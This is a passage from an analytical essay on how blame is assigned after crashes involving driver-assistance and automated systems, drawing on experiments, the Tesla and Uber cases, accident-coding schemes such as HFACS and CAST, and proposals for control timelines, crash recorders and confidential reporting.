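Participants blamed whoever had chosen the crime, even though the AI always carried it out and was therefore closest to the harm. The last two rows partly support Elish. A user who had given no instruction to make money got almost the same blame score as one who had, so people seem to hold a user responsible for more than the user decided.

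Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the person to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's causal rating but not the AI's, so an accident report that leaves out the developer may make the user seem like more of a cause.

A Level 2 car resembles the second row of the table in that the driver chooses the destination and the system chooses how to steer. Participants blamed the AI more in that row, whereas Awad's participants blamed the driver more. There are at least two likely reasons for the difference. A Level 2 driver has a duty to watch and can brake, but the user in the hacking story had no such task. The AI in that story also broke the law on purpose, unlike a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. When Carro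 and Lagnado asked participants to explain their ratings, 26% of the explanations referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to broken norms.

Other experiments have also produced mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite two driving studies in which people blamed automated systems more than they blamed humans, a healthcare study that found little difference, and a farming study in which a robot got less blame than a person for the same decision. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham point out that earlier research concentrated on single agents and supervised machines, so it revealed little about people and machines that act independently.

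None of these comparisons shows that the blame is excessive, because that requires a standard for how much is deserved. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use what a driver could reasonably have done as the standard. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect constant vigilance from drivers of partly automated cars, who have difficulty taking over at once. Their finding that people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid is better evidence for Elish's argument than a headline is.

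The same may apply to passengers who do no driving. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable*, studied how people judge users of fully driverless cars. People held users responsible because they expected users to foresee the consequences of using such a car, not because they thought users had much control over it.

### Who supplies the facts

Participants in these experiments know who did what because the researchers tell them. After a real accident, people depend on accounts from those with something to lose. When a Level 2 car crashes, its manufacturer holds most of the data, writes the report to NHTSA and can ask the agency to withhold the narrative.

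On 22 August 2026 a Tesla in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the median of a highway, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and news reports did not mention driver assistance. But Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the car's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Tesla's redactions hide the company's account of the crash from the public. The "Verified Engaged" entry doesn't establish whether the driver or the system was steering at the end. But police who don't know that a system was on have little reason to ask what it did, so the driver can get all the blame without anyone lying.

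Drivers, by contrast, have an incentive to blame the automated system. Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* that after a car crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman, the driver said it had been on Autopilot, and the woman's family sued both Tesla and the driver. Without the car's data, an investigator might never have learned that the driver had overridden the system, so good records can also protect a manufacturer.

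A manufacturer's control of the data can count against it too. At the trial over the death of Naibel Benavides Leon, the plaintiffs' lawyers suggested that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Tesla (2025), in its motion for a new trial, called this a "sideshow". Tesla noted that the judge had found neither bad faith nor any harm to the plaintiffs' case, but had let the jury hear about the data. This may well have made jurors suspicious of Tesla. If an independent body had held a copy from the start, neither side could have based much of an argument on the issue.

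### The operator in Tempe

Criminal courts provide the clearest support for Elish. In 2019 prosecutors said they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the test operator in the car for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only person a court punished, although the NTSB had also criticised Uber for poor safety practices and Arizona for weak oversight.

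This doesn't show that the conviction was unjust, since a person whose job is to watch the road can reasonably expect consequences for looking at a phone instead. But a criminal court decides only whether the accused committed an offence. It cannot record that she was partly responsible and her employer largely responsible. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered how much Uber's decisions had mattered. One of them was to disable the Volvo's automatic braking while the test system was driving. Elish reports that this braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

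Prosecutors also have a practical reason to charge an operator, since they can prove what one person did with a phone much more easily than that a company's managers were criminally careless. The result may be fair to the operator and still leave the company with too little blame.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can hold several parties responsible at once. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S past a stop sign and a flashing light and through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. He was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was on, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

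The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers better and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also said that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. According to Hanson Bridgett, the jury found in August 2025 that both a defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

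The jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to $42.6 million, according to Benson & Bingham's *Would Recent Multi-million Dollar Verdict Against Tesla Happen in Nevada*. Of that share, $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which its percentages of fault did not reduce.

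Tesla argues that McGee was the only cause, and stresses his admission that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. That admission shows that his inattention was a but-for cause, but it doesn't exclude a second one. A better argument is that none of the proposed design changes would have altered his behaviour. This is persuasive about automatic braking, since a driver who presses the accelerator is telling the car to go. It is less persuasive about limiting where Autopilot works. If Autopilot had not worked on that road, McGee might have been less willing to take his eyes off the road. Nobody can be sure, because people also reach for phones in cars without automation.

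Tesla adds that no car in 2019 had all the features that the plaintiffs wanted. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes a similar point and cites a Florida law under which courts must judge a product by the state of the art when it was made. But since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a hands-free system that monitored the driver's eyes and worked only on mapped motorways. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had also recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable conditions. So even if Tesla's claim is true, it doesn't show that the missing features were infeasible.

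In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

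The dispute over punitive damages also involves the driver's share of fault. Punitive damages concern how badly Tesla behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still bear the smaller share of fault for a crash. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) therefore proves little by contrasting the $200 million award with the jury's finding that McGee was mainly responsible. The argument for a cap is more technical and has a better chance. Florida, supported by Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or else cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla says the cap applies to the compensatory damages after the reduction for McGee's fault. If so, the punitive award would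 fall to about $128 million, and each extra point of blame on the driver would lower the cap.

Tesla has long defended lawsuits over Autopilot crashes by blaming the driver, sometimes successfully. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Benavides case was harder to defend because the victims were bystanders.

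Other cases that might have changed this pattern ended in 2026 without a verdict. In June, Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled another, over a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine, avoiding a jury trial about Elon Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Settlements leave no finding about fault, so if companies settle the cases they expect to lose, verdicts will make drivers look more responsible than they are. Benavides is a partial exception, because Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

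### What a jury's percentage measures

Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility among the parties at fault, which affects what each pays or receives. The effect on an injured driver depends on the state. Suppose a driver with $10 million in losses is 67% at fault and the carmaker 33%. Under the pure comparative fault rule that applied in Benavides, the driver would collect $3.3 million. In Nevada the driver would get nothing, because the state bars claims by people who bear most of the fault. Florida adopted a similar bar in 2023.

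Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and according to Marquette Law School, a claim for a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states. If the driver were found 49% at fault, the claim would recover $5.1 million in Nevada. A few percentage points near 50% can therefore change the outcome enormously, although jurors have no way to measure the difference between 49% and 51%. Blaming the operator too heavily does the most financial harm in this range, because it can end the operator's claim and free the manufacturer from paying anything.

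Jurors can consider how careless each party was when they assign percentages of responsibility, so the percentages don't measure how much each party caused the crash. Under California's model verdict form, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2003), jurors first decide, yes or no, whether each party was negligent and then whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. They assign percentages only after settling causation. A drunk driver will therefore usually get a larger share than one who glanced at a map, even if each could have prevented the crash by braking.

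The shares must also add up to 100%, even when each of two failures was fully necessary for the crash. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 86.7 for blame and the AI 47.4. Scaled to add up to 100, as jurors' shares must, those scores become 65% for the user and 35% for the AI, close to the split in Benavides. But the participants' ratings of how likely the theft would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly. The user's larger share would therefore reflect how they judged the user's conduct, not a belief that the user was more necessary to the theft.

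Percentages of fault also depend on which parties appear on the verdict form. Trellis' *Special Verdict Form*, from the suit over the Mountain View crash, lists California's highway agency as well as Tesla. Any share that jurors assigned to the agency for the damaged barrier would have reduced the other parties' shares, even though the barrier didn't change what the car or its driver had done. Tesla settled the case in 2024, before a jury could complete the form.

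## How to record shared causation

Jurors have to turn shared causation into percentages because courts must settle who pays. People who record accidents to prevent the next one have more freedom. The table shows how the Philadelphia crash, in which a drunk driver and Ford's BlueCruise system both failed to respond to stopped cars, might look in five kinds of record.

| Kind of record | Probable entry | Who could fill it in |
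|---|---|---|
| One primary-cause code | Driver | Anyone, in a minute |
| Unranked list of causes and contributing factors | Alcohol, likely phone use, overreliance, speeding, weak speed control, a driver monitor that missed the phone, cars stopped in the lane | Anyone with a good account of the crash |
| Layered human-factors codes | Violation (speeding); fitness for duty (alcohol); adverse mental state (overreliance); technological environment (the monitor and speed control) | Trained coders |
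| Systems analysis | An explanation of why the driver, Ford and NHTSA each acted as they did | Specialists, over weeks or months |
| Control timeline | Time-stamped changes of control, with each party's duty, information and opportunity to act | Investigators with the car's data |

### One code, or a list

A single code takes little work to record, and for some counts it is enough. But it forces the coder to leave out either the person or the machine. This matters most when a judgement about cause decides which accidents are counted. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026) asked NHTSA to count an event as a reportable safety incident only if the automated system "contributed to, failed to prevent, or could have mitigated" it. Marsh, who runs the company Robo Shepherd, fairly complains that public totals mix real failures with cases where somebody drove into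 a stationary robotaxi. Companies would also report airbag deployments separately, whatever part the system had played. But a company would have to judge causation before it counted a crash as a safety incident, and some of the crashes it left out might never reach NHTSA. For example, if a robotaxi stopped abruptly in a live lane and the car behind hit it, the company could decide that the robotaxi was merely stationary and leave the crash out of its count.

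An unranked list of causes can record both the person and the automated system. The airline pilots' federation wants air accident investigators to write such lists, and the reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose for AI incidents includes a similar list of nine boxes, among them "model issue", "user behaviour" and "unknown". But a reader cannot tell from the list whether two failures were both necessary for the accident or either would have been enough.

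It would help to also ask, for each item, whether the accident would probably still have happened if only that item had been different. For the cars stopped in the lane in Philadelphia, the answer is no. For the alcohol, the answer is unknown, because a sober driver might also have been looking at a phone. Even with these answers, the list does not record the order of events or who was in control at each point.

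### Layered codes and whether coders agree

The best-known layered scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the psychologists Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed for American military aviation. Coders sort causes into 19 categories across four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In ICAO's scheme, ADREP, coders instead list the events of a flight in order and attach factors that describe and explain each one. This preserves the sequence of events, which AI incident taxonomies lose.

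HFACS fits shared control awkwardly because it starts from a person's unsafe act. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's design choices would appear only as part of the driver's "technological environment". The supervision level would be empty because a private motorist has no supervisor. HFACS suits the Uber crash in Tempe better, because the test operator had an employer whose oversight a coder could classify.

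Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, measured how well coders agree. After HFACS training, 125 people classified 95 causes from real accident reports. Their agreement averaged 85% on the level and 69% on the category. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories. Researchers usually treat values of at least 0.80 as reliable and values from 0.667 to 0.80 as adequate only for tentative conclusions, so the categories barely met the lower standard.

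Five categories fell below it, including "skill-based error" and "decision error". The distinction between those two matters for supervised driving, where it roughly separates a driver whose attention drifts from one who chooses to pick up a phone. When 59 of the coders repeated the exercise, they chose the same category as before 78% of the time on average, but only 63% of the time for decision errors.

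Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) judged HFACS reliable. That seems right for the four levels but generous for the categories. The task was also easier than real coding because the researchers had already extracted the causes from the reports.

O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, gave coders the harder task of finding the causes themselves. The American military had added 147 detailed codes to its version of HFACS, and 123 naval aviators each used them to code one of two real accidents. They agreed well about which codes did not apply, but at least half of the aviators chose the same code in only 17 instances across the two accidents. None of these met O'Connor's demanding threshold for substantial agreement, which works out to about 89% of the group giving the same answer.

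A comparison with two experts, which does not depend on that threshold, was also discouraging. The experts picked 47 codes across the two accidents. The aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on 15 of these and significantly less often on 17. In both accidents the experts thought that crew members had failed to monitor one another, but only about a third of the aviators chose that code. There were only two experts, and they settled on their answers together, so they could have been wrong too.

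Other studies have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* reviewed 14 papers and found acceptable agreement in most, and higher agreement after more training. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* found low agreement on categories among both military air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists. Correspondence published with Burnham's *Letter to the Editor* (2017) lists possible reasons for such differences, including untrained coders, altered versions of the scheme and tests on only a few accidents.

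Volunteers who code AI incidents from news stories have less training and less evidence than most of these coders. They could probably use a few broad levels consistently, but counts of finer categories would depend partly on who did the coding.

### Why an action made sense at the time

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method that treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. The analyst maps everyone and everything that exercised control, from the driver and software up to the manufacturer and regulator. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, how it interpreted the situation, and why its action made sense at the time.

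In Philadelphia, the car warned the driver 26 seconds before the crash, and there is no sign of another warning until the last instant. The driver may have taken the silence to mean that everything was fine. Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs. NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest in helping to write standards for driver monitors, but NHTSA also said it had the expertise to write them alone.

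These explanations don't excuse anyone. A drunk driver's reasons may make sense to the driver and still be bad. Software has no reasons, so the useful question is what data it received and what rule it applied.

CAST covers organisations better than HFACS does, but its results are hard to count and depend on the analyst. Hulme, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, reports that CAST and two similar methods matched an expert's analysis only moderately well, a result the study did not consider satisfactory. One of the two was AcciMap, a diagram that places causes at levels from government down to physical events. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, found no meaningful difference between the three in how consistent analysts were when they repeated their own analyses. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) compared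 methods on the Uber crash in Tempe and recommended AcciMap. On this evidence, an investigator has no strong reason to prefer CAST to the alternatives.

### A control timeline for Philadelphia

A control timeline covers some of the same questions as CAST but links each answer to a specific time and to evidence. The entries below come from the NTSB's data. "Recorded" means a device stored the entry, "inferred" means someone worked it out from other evidence, and "unknown" means the evidence is not enough to determine it.

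| Seconds before impact | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | The driver's blood alcohol is 0.14 to 0.19, about twice the legal standard | Inferred from a hospital test 3½ hours later |
| 113 | BlueCruise is available but not on; the driver's eyes are off the road at 77 mph | Recorded |
| 107 and 106 | BlueCruise becomes unavailable, then available again; eyes still off the road | Recorded |
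| 103 | BlueCruise comes on in the mode that requires hands on the wheel | Recorded |
| 103 | The driver switched it on | Inferred from how the system works |
| 86 | BlueCruise changes to hands-free mode at 78 mph | Recorded |
| 86 to 26 | Why the car slows from 78 to 71 mph | Unknown |
| About 50 | The car passes the first 45 mph sign | Inferred from distance and speed |
| 31 or 34 to 26 | The driver looks away from the road | Inferred from the alert that follows |
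| 26 | The car gives a sound and a visual alert | Recorded |
| 23 | The driver's eyes are back on the road | Recorded |
| 23 to 5 | Whether the driver is attending to the road | Unknown |
| 5 to 0 | The monitor rates the driver attentive, with high confidence | Recorded |
| 5 to 0 | The driver is using a phone | Inferred from a photograph at 2 seconds, a later test and the lack of any response |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | The sensors track a moving vehicle about 230 feet ahead, to the right | Recorded |
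| 2.0 and 1.8 | It is the car that had just swerved round the stopped cars | Inferred |
| Before 2 | When the driver could first see the stopped cars | Unknown |
| 1 | The forward camera stores an image of a stopped car about 100 feet ahead | Recorded |
| 0.4 | The sensors register a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with zero confidence | Recorded |
| 0.2 to 0 | The car requests a collision warning | Recorded |
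| 0.2 to 0 | Whether the warning reached the driver | Unknown |
| 0 | Impact at 72 mph, with no braking or evasive steering | Recorded |

The timeline can include both the monitor's rating and the photograph, because the rating records what the software concluded about the driver's gaze. The two would contradict each other if both had to describe the driver's attention. The forward camera's records also seem to conflict. The camera stored an image of the stopped car, with what looks like a person beside it, a full second before impact, yet the camera system never identified a threat. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds came from radar alone.

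The NTSB named overreliance in its probable cause, but the earliest entries show that the driver's eyes were off the road at 113, 107 and 106 seconds, before BlueCruise was on. The driver may only have been looking at the controls. If this driver tended to look away from the road with or without automation, however, overreliance explains less of the crash than the NTSB's statement suggests. Three entries are too few to tell which explanation is right, but someone who read only the probable cause would have no reason to consider the second.

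A second table lists duties, which come from laws, manuals and safety standards and so do not appear in recorded data. Each entry should name its source.

| Party | Duty and its source | Information | Opportunity to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | To watch the road (Level 2 role), keep to 45 mph and stay sober (traffic law) | Speed-limit signs and one alert (recorded); sight of the stopped cars, for how long is unknown | Could slow down or switch BlueCruise off at any time (inferred) |
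| Ford | To sell a reasonably safe car (product law); no federal standard for BlueCruise | Did not expect its sensors to recognise a stationary car at night at high speed (recorded, from Ford's statement to the NTSB) | Before sale, could have made BlueCruise depend on speed control and emergency braking (inferred) |
| NHTSA | To set safety standards (federal law) | NTSB recommendations on driver monitoring from 2020 (recorded) | Nearly four years in which to act on them (inferred) |
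| The car's software | None; Ford gave it the task of steering and holding speed and distance | A map with an outdated 55 mph limit (recorded); one weak signal from the stopped car (recorded) | 0.4 seconds, enough to take off less than 9 mph (inferred) |

Even the outdated limit in the car's map was 17 mph below its speed.

### The argument for timelines

The argument for recording accidents this way is that a single label leaves out who had control and when, people need that information to prevent future accidents, and machines can record it.

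The claim about labels is easy to defend, since neither "human" nor "AI" would show that control had changed hands before the fence crash in Austin. A written narrative can show this, but someone who only counts codes would miss it.

The claim about prevention holds better for some accidents than for others. In the fence crash, the remedy depends on who was steering, since it could be a better planner or a better video link. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise had control for the last 103 seconds, and the earlier mode changes seem to have had little influence on the NTSB's recommendations. Those rested more on the phone test and on Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without speed control. When a supervisor fails to step in, investigators learn more from what each party could perceive and do than from the changes of control, so the record needs the columns for information and opportunity as well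 as a list of mode changes.

Ford's cars stored most of the Philadelphia entries, although no federal rule required it. But recording can fail. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have stored the same data saved nothing. Ford suggested that the car suddenly lost power, but police video shows its hazard lights flashing after the crash. The person's part is harder to record, because a camera can show where someone is looking but not what they are paying attention to.

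The argument supports timelines for serious accidents in which the machine kept good data, but not asking everyone who reports a faulty chatbot to reconstruct one.

### Cost, lawsuits, trade secrets and false precision

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost. All the entries on mode changes and alerts from 113 to 23 seconds came from seven short lines of data, and NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 passenger vehicles could already record crashes. Investigators' time costs more. The NTSB published its findings on Philadelphia two years after the crash, and no agency could spend that long on every collision. A cheaper report with only the recorded entries would suit most crashes that put someone in hospital.

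Manufacturers may fear that a timeline will help someone sue them, and drivers have similar worries. The San Antonio driver told Ford about "definitely paying attention to the road" but declined, through a lawyer, to speak to the NTSB. Good data make such accounts less important and can also protect a manufacturer, as in the Texas house crash. If recording is voluntary, a company that stores less has less to hand over in court, which is a reason to make recording compulsory. The American rule that separates NTSB investigators' facts from the Board's conclusions in civil suits could also apply to timelines.

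Privacy is a stronger objection to detailed logging than liability. Sidhu and colleagues note that such logging conflicts with collecting as little personal data as possible, and that attackers can sometimes recover identities from data that a company has anonymised. The best compromise is probably to store the record in the car and overwrite it unless there is a crash. This would also leave fewer gaps than sending data to the manufacturer, which owners may be able to stop. BlueCruise owners, for example, have to agree to share data with Ford, but they can later opt out and keep using the system.

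The trade secrets objection is weak for the timeline itself because a timeline needs only states and commands, such as "on" or "warning requested", not the software that produced them. The NTSB has published Ford's detection distances and confidence scores for the last two seconds in Philadelphia, which is more detail than most timelines would need. Secret data formats are a bigger obstacle. Ford had to obtain a special tool from the driver monitor's supplier to read the module, and without Ford's help neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on. Manufacturers could publish the format without revealing how the system makes decisions.

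The most serious objection to this kind of record is that it can look more precise than it is. The police put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., but the car's data show 3:16. The seconds in the timeline depend on how the NTSB aligned the clocks of two sources, so the early entries may be slightly out of step with those in the last five seconds. The entry stated most confidently, that the driver was attentive, was probably wrong. Showing each entry's status and source, and its margin of error where known, reduces the danger, but readers may still skip the status column, as they skip the contributing factors in a statement of probable cause.

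### What recorders should store

American rules for crash recorders do not cover driver assistance. In 2024 NHTSA extended the period that recorders must store from 5 seconds before a crash to 20, and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten, but added nothing about automation. The NTSB had asked for data on automation in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA planned to start work on a rule, then dropped the plan in 2025.

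In its 2026 report the NTSB tried again, recommending that every new car with a Level 2 system record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, when it was on, when it rejected an attempt to switch it on, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in it or in related systems such as emergency braking. A record of rejected attempts would help with crashes that count as "engaged" only because someone tried to switch the system on.

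According to the NTSB, the European Union has required new models since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024, to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

In the Philadelphia crash, a 20-second recording window would have missed the alert 26 seconds before the crash. A 30-second window would have included the alert but not the activation of BlueCruise, 103 seconds before the crash. The UN proposal to store 240 seconds of driver-monitoring warnings would reach back far enough, but it doesn't cover changes of control.

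Logging events would be better than choosing a recording window. UN Regulation 157 already requires Level 3 lane-keeping systems to log every change of control and the reason for each takeover request. A Level 2 car could keep the same kind of log for the whole journey, plus a detailed record of the last 20 or 30 seconds.

An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data, and American rules for newer airliners require it to include the modes of the automatic flight control system. Even so, the Air Inter investigators could not tell how the aircraft got into its descent mode, because the recorder did not store the pilots' selections. Ford's data have the same gap, since they do not distinguish mode changes made by the driver from those made by the system. Any record of shared control should include who commanded each change and what the sensors detected, neither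 of which is on the NTSB's minimum list.

### First accounts and later findings

A timeline takes months to compile, so the record needs a first account that somebody revises later. Sidhu and colleagues propose marking each report as initial, follow-up or final, and linking related reports with a shared number. Reporters would mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. In the template, they would first describe what the system did, under the instruction "Avoid causal explanations", and list suspected factors later in a separate field.

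The template's most valuable feature is that it separates behaviour from suspected cause. The Philadelphia driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph. An initial report should record this as the driver's statement. The final report should add the measured 72 mph beside it, with its source, and leave the original visible, so that readers could later see why early news stories differed. European and American air accident investigators already work in stages. ICAO requires a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and asks for the final report within a year if possible.

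The template could also separate suspicions from findings, since a tick beside "user behaviour" in a final report might still be only the company's opinion. Each causal entry should name the person or body that made it and state whether they had examined the evidence independently.

These methods work only if the crash is reported. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes with NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports began that way. Ford's data programmes did not transmit airbag deployments. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's file probably understates the number of such crashes, and recommended that cars with Level 2 systems notify their makers of crashes automatically. Such a rule would improve the record more than any new column on the form.

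### Protecting people who report

Cars cannot report everything, and a safety monitor who grabs the wheel in time, or an engineer who stops an agent from deleting a database, may be the only one who knows how close the accident was. O'Connor cites the psychologist James Reason's view that in a good safety culture people are treated justly and are willing to report problems, and adds that underreporting is common.

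The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, is a model. Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The system works partly because NASA is not the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection excludes crimes and accidents, so it would not have helped the Philadelphia driver.

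AI companies have much less in place, at least in public. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only four (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI) included an explicit channel for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Such a channel doesn't by itself protect employees who use it from losing their jobs.

Protection should extend to the people who supervise machines, because they often admit their own mistakes in their reports. Someone who writes "the car missed a cyclist and I braked late" is reporting two failures, and will leave out the second if it could lead to dismissal. The record would then show the machine's error but not the supervisor's, which is as misleading as a record that blames the supervisor alone.

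Once NASA has removed the names to keep the reports confidential, investigators cannot go back with further questions. Because the reports are voluntary, they also cannot show how often something happens. They are still the best source on prevented crashes, which crash data omit entirely. Marsh wants companies to report when an automated system prevented a crash, so that they get credit for it. The same form should have a box for crashes that a person prevented when the system was about to cause them.
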